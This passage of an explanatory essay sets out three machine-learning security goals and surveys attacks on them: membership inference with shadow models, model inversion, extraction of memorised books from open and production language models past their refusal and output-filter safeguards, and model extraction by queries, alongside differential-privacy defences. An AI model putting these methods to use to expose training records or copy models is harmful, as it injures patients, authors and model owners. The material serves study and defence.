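# Training-data privacy, model secrecy and model reliability: three security goals for machine learning

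## What are the three goals, and whom does each protect?

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program from examples. To build software that tells malignant moles from harmless ones, a programmer collects photographs that doctors have labelled and runs a procedure that finds a rule to fit them, instead of writing the rules herself. The result, called a model, can label photographs that no doctor has looked at.

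Training-data privacy means nobody can learn from a model which records it was trained on or what they contained. Model secrecy means someone who can only send the model inputs and read its answers cannot recover its parameters or build a working copy. Model reliability means the model behaves as people would predict, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs designed to make it fail.

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on its past patients' records and sells access to it. A clinic's software sends a new patient's test results to the hospital's server, which returns a probability for each of several diseases. The past patients want their records to stay private. The hospital has spent money on the model and does not want customers to copy it. The clinics and the people they treat, most of whom will never know the model exists, want sound diagnoses.

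### From records to a model

The hospital's records are its training data. Each record pairs an input x, a list of numbers such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, with a label y, the disease doctors eventually found. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks and defences in machine learning, describes most models as functions h(x; θ). Here θ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output for each input. Training is the search for good values of these parameters, of which a small classifier may have a few thousand and a large language model hundreds of billions.

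The measure of "good" is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the label. A common choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the model gives a diabetic patient a 90 per cent chance of diabetes, the loss on that record is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At 10 per cent the loss is 2.3. With ℓ for the loss on one record, the training procedure looks for parameters that make the average over all n records small:

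average loss = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

To get there it follows the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. So the procedure moves each parameter a small step the other way,

new θ = θ − η · gradient,

where η is the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of records at each step. Every record in the batch adds its own term to the gradient. That is how a single patient can leave a mark on the finished parameters.

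Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023) point out in *Security and Privacy of AI* that training takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, while an attacker holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. He can then work out which way to nudge a patient's values to increase the model's error.

When training ends, the hospital fixes θ and runs the model on test data, which are records it kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of these records it gets right. The hospital then puts the model behind the interface, where each input a clinic sends is a query. The same terms apply to large language models with little change. Their training data is text, the label for a stretch of text is the next word or word fragment, and a query is a prompt.

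### What an attacker can see

A clinic has black-box access to the hospital's model, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the parameters. Anyone who has the parameters has white-box access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, also describes "gray-box" cases in between, such as when an attacker knows the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) but not its parameters.

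Black-box access varies in degree. An interface that returns a probability for every disease gives an attacker much more information than one that returns only a diagnosis. Some language-model interfaces return the probabilities of individual words, or let the user adjust how the model picks among them. In *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, a lecture on the assumptions behind such research, Asokan says that a proper description of an attacker also covers the data he already holds, how many queries he may send, and whether he can adapt each query to earlier answers.

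Definitions of "white-box" differ. Vassilev and colleagues define it as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, while Papernot and colleagues require only some information about the model or its data. A narrow definition, knowledge of the parameters alone, suits privacy best, because an attacker who already has the training data has no private records left to discover.

A black-box model can also become a white-box one. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, lists three ways this can happen: an insider leaks the model, someone reverse-engineers the software on a device that runs it, or a customer builds a substitute from the answers to well-chosen queries. This is one reason to test a model against white-box attackers even when its owner plans to sell only query access. Another, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that such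 tests show how a system performs in the worst case.

The 2018 version of *SoK*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, describes a deployed system as having data owners, providers, consumers and outsiders, and its designer has to decide how far to trust each. In the hospital's case, a clinic is a consumer. Reliability protects the clinic, among others, but the clinic is also the most likely attacker on training-data privacy and model secrecy, because it pays for the access that those attacks need.

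### The goals side by side

| | Training-data privacy | Model secrecy | Model reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Individual training records | The parameters, and the owner's position as the only supplier of the model | The match between what the model does and what people expect of it |
| Whom it protects | Patients whose records the hospital used | The hospital, as owner | Clinics, the people they treat, and bystanders whom a wrong output can hurt |
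| Who attacks | A customer, or anyone who obtains the parameters | A customer, often a would-be competitor | Anyone who can alter an input or slip records into the training data; sometimes nobody |
| What the attacker can see | Outputs, and in the harder case the parameters | Outputs only | Anything from outputs alone to parameters and training data |
| What counts as a breach | The attacker learns from the model that a given record was in the training data, or learns what it contained | The attacker recovers parameters or builds a surrogate model, a copy that does the same job | The model behaves on some input in a way that people would not have predicted |
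| Main attacks | Membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion, training-data extraction | Model extraction, including distillation without permission | Adversarial examples, poisoning, backdoors, jailbreaks, prompt injection |

**Privacy.** An attacker who learns only that a person's record was in the training data has still breached that person's privacy. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where anyone who learns that a person took part also learns the diagnosis.

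Training-data privacy covers only the records used to train a model. When a clinic sends a new patient's results to the hospital's model, the hospital sees them. The clinic may object, but that is a matter of query privacy, which has other remedies. If the hospital later trains on those results, they become training records too. The goal also excludes documents that a language model reads while it answers, and the security of records on the hospital's own disks. Cryptographic methods can hide the data during training, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that the resulting model may still reveal its training data to people who query it.

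Less obviously, training-data privacy also doesn't cover facts about the whole population. In an attack called property inference, an attacker works out, for example, what fraction of the hospital's patients had a certain condition. This might embarrass the hospital, and Vassilev and colleagues list property inference among attacks on data privacy, but it need not reveal any single patient's record. They also report that several teams tried to prevent it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result of training, and got negative results. Limiting one record's influence does little to hide a pattern that thousands of records share.

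**Model secrecy** here covers only theft by people who query the model. A burglar who copies the parameter file from the hospital's server has also stolen the model, but the remedy is better server security, which would be the same for a payroll database. Papernot and colleagues likewise set aside attacks through the system that hosts the data and model during training, as a traditional problem of access control. This boundary is narrower than NIST's. Vassilev and colleagues count as model extraction some attacks that read a model off its hardware, for instance from the electromagnetic signals a chip emits while computing. Those attacks yield the parameters, but they need more than a customer's login.

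Whether copying a model breaches secrecy also depends on the owner's permission. If the hospital licenses a clinic to train a smaller model on its model's answers, the clinic gets a copy without a breach. An owner can also give up secrecy altogether by publishing the model's parameters, as developers of open-weight language models do. The patients are still entitled to privacy after that, but their privacy is harder to protect because every attacker has white-box access.

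**Reliability.** A reliable model needs more than high accuracy on test data. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 10,000 records and the model gets 99 per cent right. The 100 errors might be scattered among common diseases, or they might be all 100 patients in the test set who had one rare cancer. Papernot and colleagues explain that training minimises an average loss and test accuracy estimates an average, so errors in a region where records seldom fall have little effect on either. In the extreme, a model could score 100 per cent and still be wrong throughout a region of probability zero. Ordinary patients' records will rarely fall in such a region, but an attacker can choose inputs that do.

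A model can also be unreliable without an attacker. Papernot describes a model that a medical insurer uses to sort applicants into three classes: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. The model's last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one across those classes, so the model cannot output "none of these". It must still choose one of the three for a nearsighted applicant, and Papernot counts any choice as an error, even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. "Low risk" arguably fits that applicant, but the error is clearer in the hospital's case, where a patient whose disease is not on the list gets a diagnosis from the list, possibly with a high probability.

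Much of the security literature leaves out failures that involve no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, exclude flaws such as plain inaccuracy from their scope. There is a decent case for grouping these failures with attacks, since both can come from a gap between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. A patient whose disease was missing from the training data creates that gap by accident and an attacker creates it on purpose, but the wrong treatment harms the person who receives it either way.

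Reliability does not cover a server that is down or slow, because this breaks no expectation about what the model computes. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro list fairness and explainability as separate objectives, which seems correct here too, because a model can predictably treat one group of patients worse than another.

### How this differs from older schemes

Computer security traditionally divides its aims into confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (preventing tampering with a system's behaviour) and availability (keeping the service usable). Papernot and colleagues apply this scheme to machine learning. In their usage, an attack on confidentiality tries to expose either the model's structure and parameters or the data behind it (their example is patient data), while an attack on integrity induces outputs of the attacker's choosing. They call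 availability "ill defined for a model in isolation", since it makes sense only for the system around the model. They add privacy as a fourth property but discuss it together with confidentiality because the attacks have such similar goals and methods.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps the same broad structure but uses "privacy" where traditional cybersecurity would say "confidentiality". Its top-level attacker goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, plus misuse for generative systems, in which someone gets round the restrictions that an owner has placed on a model. Privacy compromise includes model extraction, membership inference and data reconstruction. Vassilev and colleagues explain that they use "privacy" because researchers in this field have tended to use it for attacks on both the model and the data. One level down, the taxonomy distinguishes "data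 privacy attacks" from "model privacy attacks".

Compared with these schemes, the three goals split confidentiality into training-data privacy and model secrecy, and they leave out availability. They also broaden integrity into model reliability, which covers protection against accidents and misuse. Misuse belongs here because an owner who trained a model to refuse certain requests does not expect a cleverly worded prompt to undo the refusal.

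The older grouping makes sense for sorting attacks by method. A customer who wants the hospital's records and one who wants its model both start by sending queries and studying the answers, and an engineer who watches the interface for suspicious traffic may catch both.

Model secrecy and training-data privacy protect different parties, although NIST groups both under privacy. A hospital loses money when a competitor copies its model, so it has good reason to watch for copying. When a patient's record leaks, most of the harm falls on the patient, who can't monitor the interface and may never find out. A hospital that reports "we protect privacy" in NIST's sense could have spent its whole budget on protecting its own model.

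The guarantees also differ. Vassilev and colleagues state that differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about individual records but doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction, because it is meant to protect the training data, not the model. A buyer who reads "differentially private" on a specification sheet therefore learns something about how the patients are protected, but not whether the model's owner is. Asokan avoids this confusion by using the term "model confidentiality" when the model is at risk.

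The three goals are separate, but they can affect one another. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards further attacks, since someone who has recovered the parameters can mount attacks that need white-box access. Defences may also interact, but Asokan observes that researchers typically evaluate a defence only against the risk they designed it to address.

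## How does training data leak, and what can be guaranteed against it?

A single patient's record usually has little effect on the hospital's finished model. If the data include ten thousand diabetics with similar blood values, leaving one of them out would give almost the same model. The record of a patient with a rare combination of symptoms can have a larger effect, because it may be the only one from which the model could have learned the right answer for her. A model has memorised a record to the extent that leaving the record out of the training data would have changed the model.

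Attacks on training data differ in how much they reveal. Membership inference reveals only that a record was in the training data. Model inversion reveals recognisable features of a person or a class, and extraction recovers the record word for word.

### Membership inference

An attacker who uses membership inference already has a record and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. A data owner can apply the same method to prove that somebody used her data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage.

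Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker sees the record and its correct label, can query the model, and can get more data from that population. He must then decide whether the record was in the training set.

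The simplest membership inference attack uses the model's loss. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss on the record being tested falls below some threshold.

In 2017 Shokri and colleagues introduced a more elaborate attack. The attacker can't see the hospital's training set, but he can train imitations of its model, called shadow models, on similar data of his own. Because he knows which records each shadow model trained on, he can train a separate classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on those records from their outputs on other records. He then queries the hospital's model with the patient's record and feeds the output to that classifier.

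The weakness of both attacks is that they make no allowance for how hard a particular record is. A textbook case of diabetes gets a low loss from any decent model, whether or not that patient was in the data. An odd case may get a fairly high loss even from a model that trained on it. What the attacker needs to know is how models treat this record when they have trained on it and how they treat it when they have not. Carlini and colleagues built their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, around that comparison:

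1. The attacker draws many random training sets, arranged so that the target record is in half of them, and trains a shadow model on each.
2. He asks every shadow model for the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label, and converts it to v = ln(p/(1 − p)). Raw probabilities crowd together near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. He fits one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the values from the rest, with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out.
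4. He queries the hospital's model, computes v for its answer, and takes the ratio of the two likelihoods:

Λ = N(v; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(v; μ_out, σ²_out)

5. If Λ is above a threshold, he guesses "member".

Suppose the hospital's model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 97 per cent in both the odd case and the textbook case, so that v is 3.5 each time. For the odd case, shadow models that trained on the record might average 4 and those that did not might average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The ratio is then about 20, which is decent evidence of membership. For the textbook case, the averages might be 4.1 and 4.0 with the same standard deviation. The ratio is then about 0.95, which is almost no evidence either way.

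An attacker can use the same few hundred shadow models to test every candidate record, because each model's random training set contains about half of the candidates. Carlini and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, in which the attacker never trains on the target record and only checks whether the real model is suspiciously confident about it. At a strict threshold, this version found at most 20 per cent fewer members than the best full attack with the same number of shadow models.

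### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Carlini and colleagues ran these attacks on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it on 25,000 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The classifier was not badly overfitted, with 92 per cent accuracy on unseen images. The loss attack guessed membership correctly about 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should be most reliable, only 48 per cent were members. The attack was good at recognising images that were not in the training data, which does not harm anyone's privacy in this setting.

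They therefore recommend a different measure. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that he wrongly labels as members. The attacker sets a threshold strict enough to keep the false-positive rate very low, say 0.1 per cent, and the researcher reports the resulting true-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, this was 0 per cent for the loss attack, 0.3 per cent for the attack of Shokri and colleagues and 8.4 per cent for LiRA. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 59.4, 59.6 and 63.8 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, LiRA's true-positive rate was 27.6 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the older shadow-model attack.

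To see why the strict setting matters, suppose 10,000 of a district's 100,000 people are in the hospital's training data. An attacker who is right 60 per cent of the time, for members and non-members alike, would name 6,000 patients and 36,000 people who were never patients, so his list would be nearly useless. With LiRA's figures on CIFAR-10, he would have a list that a blackmailer could use, with 840 patients and 90 others.

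An attack's average accuracy can also hide how badly it exposes some people. Carlini and colleagues describe two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses at random about everybody else, so it is a complete breach for the users it identifies. The other is useless because it is right only 50.05 per cent of the time for each user.

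### Model inversion

In model inversion, unlike membership inference, the attacker starts without a candidate record. Suppose a company has trained a classifier to recognise its employees' faces, and an attacker has the classifier's parameters and one employee's name. The attacker wants an image that the classifier matches to that name with high probability.

An attacker could try to reconstruct a face by starting from grey noise and adjusting the pixels along the gradient with respect to the input. Far more images get a high score from the classifier than look like faces, so the search tends to end in a speckled pattern that the classifier labels with high confidence but no person would recognise.

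An image generator narrows the search. This is a separate model G that turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The attacker trains it on public photographs of other people, so that nearly everything it produces looks like a face. Then he searches over z instead of over pixels:

choose z to minimise ℓ(h(G(z); θ), y) + λ · R(z)

The first term is small when the classifier h classifies the generated face as employee y. The second, R(z), penalizes lists of numbers unlike those used to train the generator, because the generator tends to turn them into malformed faces, and λ sets the penalty's weight. At each step the attacker generates a picture, runs the classifier on it, computes the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to z, and changes z slightly. He repeats this from several starting points and keeps the best result. With only black-box access, he can't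 compute the gradient and must estimate which way to change z from the answers to many more queries.

Carlini and colleagues describe inversion as recovering aggregate details of a class rather than individual training examples. The privacy risk depends on what a class represents. Each class in the face recogniser is one person, so even a blurry average of her photographs identifies her. In the hospital's model a class is a disease, and a typical record for diabetes reveals little about any one diabetic.

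The generator supplies much of what makes the picture from an inversion attack convincing, and the skin, lighting and pose may all come from the public photographs. A sharp face is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless it resembles the employee more than the face that the same procedure produces from a classifier that was not trained on her photographs. The picture may also be clearer if the target model was trained to resist adversarial examples.

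### Language models: faint traces of most text, strong traces of some

Researchers had trouble running strong membership inference attacks on language models because training even one shadow model takes a lot of compute. Many used attacks that needed less compute but often did no better than guessing. Others reported good results, but they compared training text with text written after the training cut-off, so their attacks may only have distinguished old text from new.

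Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the full experiment. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the highest AUC was 0.699. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

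AUC is the kind of average Carlini and colleagues warned about, so a low value does not show that every text is safe. A more direct result is that, of the thousand texts LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for a model of 140 million parameters, 713 were members. The other 287 were wrong guesses, too many for an attacker to do much with the list. Still, today's leading models are far larger than any in this experiment, and the risk did not rise or fall steadily with size, so these results may not hold for them.

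When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on half as many texts but showed it each one twice, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes over its data. These results fit the explanation in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) that large models overfit less to individual samples because they train on more data for fewer passes. Some attackers now pool the weak signals from many texts to test whether a whole dataset was in the training data.

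A model may also reproduce its training text. Research on extracting this text from large language models goes back to a 2021 attack by another team that included Carlini, and by 2023 there was a standard test. The researcher takes 100 tokens (words or word fragments) of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50, and counts a success if it produces the other 50. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that most earlier work accepts only an exact match, which misses passages reproduced with a word or a comma changed.

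Such a test can also overestimate memorization, because a model may complete a predictable sentence correctly without having trained on it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with Wikipedia text and OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it did so correctly for 7.54 per cent of training passages and for 1.84 per cent of comparable passages it had never seen. About 24 per cent of the apparent successes were therefore false positives.

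Their remedy is to score N unseen passages of the same kind in the same way and to compute, for each suspected training passage,

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If a suspect passage outscores all 999 unseen passages, its p-value is 0.001. The comparison works only if the unseen passages were not in the training data, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues count a near-duplicate of a training text as a training text.

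Earlier work on books had included controls of this sort. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 200 books and 14 models. They multiplied the probabilities of individual tokens, instead of sampling outputs, to compute the probability that a model would continue 50 tokens of a book with exactly the next 50. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of the whole continuation is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. In books published after the models were trained, only boilerplate and popular quotations came anywhere near that threshold.

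Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, 43 per cent of the text lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the figure was 0.12 per cent. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model regenerated nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Its extraction rate on random passages from the book collection in its training data was only about 0.6 per cent, but that average doesn't show how much of any particular book it had memorised.

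Repetition probably explains much of this too, since popular books are quoted all over the internet. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it still reproduced famous quotations from one of the books, including a passage from the King James Bible.

Companies that offer language models as a service add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They recovered 4.0 per cent of one *Harry Potter* novel with GPT-4.1, 70.3 per cent with Grok 3, 76.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all nearly word for word. They used different settings for each system, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright,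 recovered 10 per cent or less. When they published, after giving the companies 90 days' notice, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. In the debate that has followed, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats it as well established that some open and production models memorise enormous amounts of copyrighted text, measured in raw quantity and not as a share of the training data.

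Researchers use famous books partly because anyone can check the answer. The book results probably overstate the danger to a private letter that appears once in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found that, of the 713 texts LiRA had correctly identified as training data, even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90 per cent confidence.

A model can also memorise text that no customer could get it to produce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, even a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ of generating the passage could be too high to explain without memorisation. Nobody will ever see such a passage by sampling answers, and the researchers call text "extractable" only if a realistic number of queries will almost certainly produce it. Someone with the parameters, however, can compute the probability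 directly and so confirm a suspicion that the model memorised the passage.

### What differential privacy promises

The attacks so far show what leaked from particular models. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a model doesn't leak, since the next attacker may have a better method. Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training procedure, and it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

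Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and for every set S of models that training might produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one patient can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε and δ were both 0, the patient's record would have no effect, and the model could not learn anything from anyone. The outcome here is the complete set of parameters, so the guarantee holds against white-box attackers. It also holds if the attacker knows every other record, or planted some of them to make the target easier to find, because the definition covers every pair of datasets that differ by one record.

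The limit on membership inference follows in two lines. Take S to be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "member". If the patient was in the data, the probability of landing in S is his true-positive rate. If she was not, it is his false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a negligible δ, an epsilon of 1 caps the true-positive rate at about 0.27 per cent, and an epsilon of 3 caps it at about 2 per cent. At epsilon 8 the bound is 298 per cent, so it sets no limit. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped gives a second cap, but at epsilon 8 that cap is 99.97 per cent. A model trained at epsilon 8 may well resist every known attack, but its owner is then relying on the failure of those attacks rather than on the theorem.

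The inequality can also be used to calculate a lower bound on epsilon from an attack's results. LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 is 84 times the false-positive rate. The natural logarithm of 84 is 4.4, so the training procedure's epsilon can't have been lower than about 4.4. An engineer can use an attack this way to audit a claimed guarantee. If the attack does better than the claimed epsilon allows, there is a bug somewhere.

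### Training with DP-SGD

Ordinary training has no such limit, because a single unusual record can have an enormous gradient. DP-SGD changes the procedure in two places, by clipping each record's gradient and by adding noise. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random, with every record having the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ separately for each record i in the batch.
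3. Clip it. If the length of gᵢ is greater than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C, so that gᵢ becomes gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the parameters a small step against this noisy average, as in ordinary training.

After clipping, no patient can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a shift of that size. Each step still leaks a little information, so a separate calculation, called privacy accounting, adds up the losses over all steps and gives the final epsilon for a chosen δ. Choosing batches at random reduces the total privacy loss because most steps don't include a given patient. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software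 library with components for clipping, noise, batch selection, accounting and auditing.

Noise does less harm in a large batch, because step 4 divides the same amount of noise by a larger number. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, using a σ of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Averaged over such a batch, the noise vector has a length of roughly 0.04 C. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, its length would be about 19 C, and the noise would overwhelm the average of the clipped gradients, which can never be longer than C. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, a post announcing the model, therefore advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without differential privacy.

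### VaultGemma: what privacy cost, and what it covers

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. It was then the largest language model with open parameters to have been trained with differential privacy from the beginning. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team did not add privacy only at the end. Many developers apply DP-SGD only during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. This protects only the fine-tuning data and does not remove personal details that the model may have memorised earlier.

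VaultGemma's accuracy suffered, as these percentages on three standard tests show:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says private training now produces a model about as useful as a non-private one from roughly five years earlier. That seems accurate for the science questions, but it seems to overstate VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 is clearly ahead, and slightly understate it on TriviaQA. Privacy does not account for all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the training data and recipe of Gemma 2, an earlier generation.

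Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Carlini and colleagues cite work begun by Feldman suggesting that a model must memorise some examples to generalise as well as possible. If only one patient in the data has a certain disease, a model can hardly get the next such patient right without depending on that record, and a small epsilon prevents that dependence.

In return, VaultGemma guarantees an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this caps the true-positive rate at about 0.74 per cent. What the guarantee protects depends on what counts as one record, known as the privacy unit. For VaultGemma it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers split long documents across several sequences and combined short ones in a single sequence.

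Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model will generally be able to supply a fact that many sequences contain, but essentially not one that occurs in a single sequence. The guarantee therefore protects a stray email about somebody's illness, but not a person whose illness comes up in dozens of forum posts, or the whole of a long medical file that spans many sequences. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit wherever the data divide clearly by user. For the hospital, that unit would be the patient, with all her visits, and reaching the same epsilon would take more noise or more data.

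Repeated text weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. If a sequence occurs k times, removing every copy amounts to k single-record changes, so the epsilon for the group is k times as large. For VaultGemma, the cap of 0.74 per cent rises to about 5.5 per cent for two copies and 40 per cent for three. With four copies, the calculated cap exceeds 100 per cent and so sets no limit. The technical report treats repeated sequences as separate units. It also says that sampling could include a document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was fewer than three. Copies already on the web add to these counts.

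So the choice of test text matters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training sequences, sampled evenly across the different sources, and detected no memorisation, exact or approximate. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose text more likely to be memorised, using about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained without differential privacy, and 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B.

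Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained these passages, and they did not compare them with matched unseen text. Some of the completions may have been predictable, but others can't have been, such as the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that looks random. These results don't contradict Google's guarantee, which never covered text with five copies. But they do mean that "no detectable memorisation" describes a typical training sequence and is weak evidence about the sequences most at risk.

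### Deduplication and output filters

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, directly addresses this weakness. Diwan and colleagues cite earlier findings that sequences which occur only once are almost never memorised or practical to extract. Deduplication also takes less computation than DP-SGD and need not reduce accuracy. A developer can use both, which brings a guarantee per sequence closer to a guarantee per text.

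Deduplication alone puts no numerical limit on how much can still leak. Exact-match deduplication misses copies of a letter with different headers, or a book that a thousand websites quote in pieces. Even a record that appears only once can leak if the model is trained on the same data many times, as image classifiers usually are. Most of the CIFAR-10 images that LiRA identified appeared in the training set only once.

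Output filters compare a model's output with text that it should not reveal and block any match. They stop much accidental copying. But a filter that looks for exact matches will pass a version with a few words changed, and the results of Ahmed and colleagues show how much text could get through the safeguards of commercial systems in 2025. Filters also do little against membership inference, where the attacker needs only the model's confidence in a record he already has. And because they leave the parameters unchanged, they do not protect against an attacker who has the parameter file and can run the model without the filter.

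## How can a black-box user copy a model, and what slows the copying?

A clinic learns a little about the hospital's model from every diagnosis it buys. If it collects enough diagnoses, it can build its own model and stop paying. The number it needs depends on what kind of copy it wants.

### Three things a copier may want

The most ambitious goal in copying a model is to recover the parameters themselves. A less ambitious goal is fidelity, meaning that the copy, or surrogate model, gives the same answer as the original on every input, mistakes included. The least ambitious is accuracy, meaning that the copy does the job equally well. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) connects these goals with motives. A thief who wants to stop paying for the original cares about accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack wants fidelity, because he plans to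 study the copy for weaknesses in the original.

Suppose the hospital's model diagnoses 90 of 100 test patients correctly. A copy that makes the same ten mistakes has perfect fidelity and 90 per cent accuracy. Another copy corrects eight of those mistakes and makes three new ones, so it is 95 per cent accurate but agrees with the original on at most 89 patients. A clinic that wants free diagnoses should prefer the more accurate copy, and an attacker looking for inputs that fool the hospital's model should prefer the faithful one.

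Even a perfect attack can't always recover the original parameters, because different parameters can compute the same function. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged. An attacker can use any equivalent set of parameters to copy the model's behavior equally well.

Model secrecy covers all three aims because it rules out both recovering the parameters and building a working copy. A competitor that reaches the same accuracy using its own records and its own doctors' labels doesn't violate model secrecy, even if the two models agree almost everywhere.

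The distinction between copying a model's behaviour and recovering its parameters matters when an owner claims that a defence works. The hospital could hide every parameter and still lose its customers to a surrogate that diagnoses just as well. An attacker could also recover a whole layer of a model's parameters without getting a model they could sell, as happened with two of OpenAI's language models in 2024.

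### Solving for the parameters

Some models are so simple that copying them is school algebra. A logistic regression with two inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Anyone who sees p can undo the squeezing, because ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Every answer is therefore a linear equation in the three unknowns. Three queries are enough:

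| Input (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
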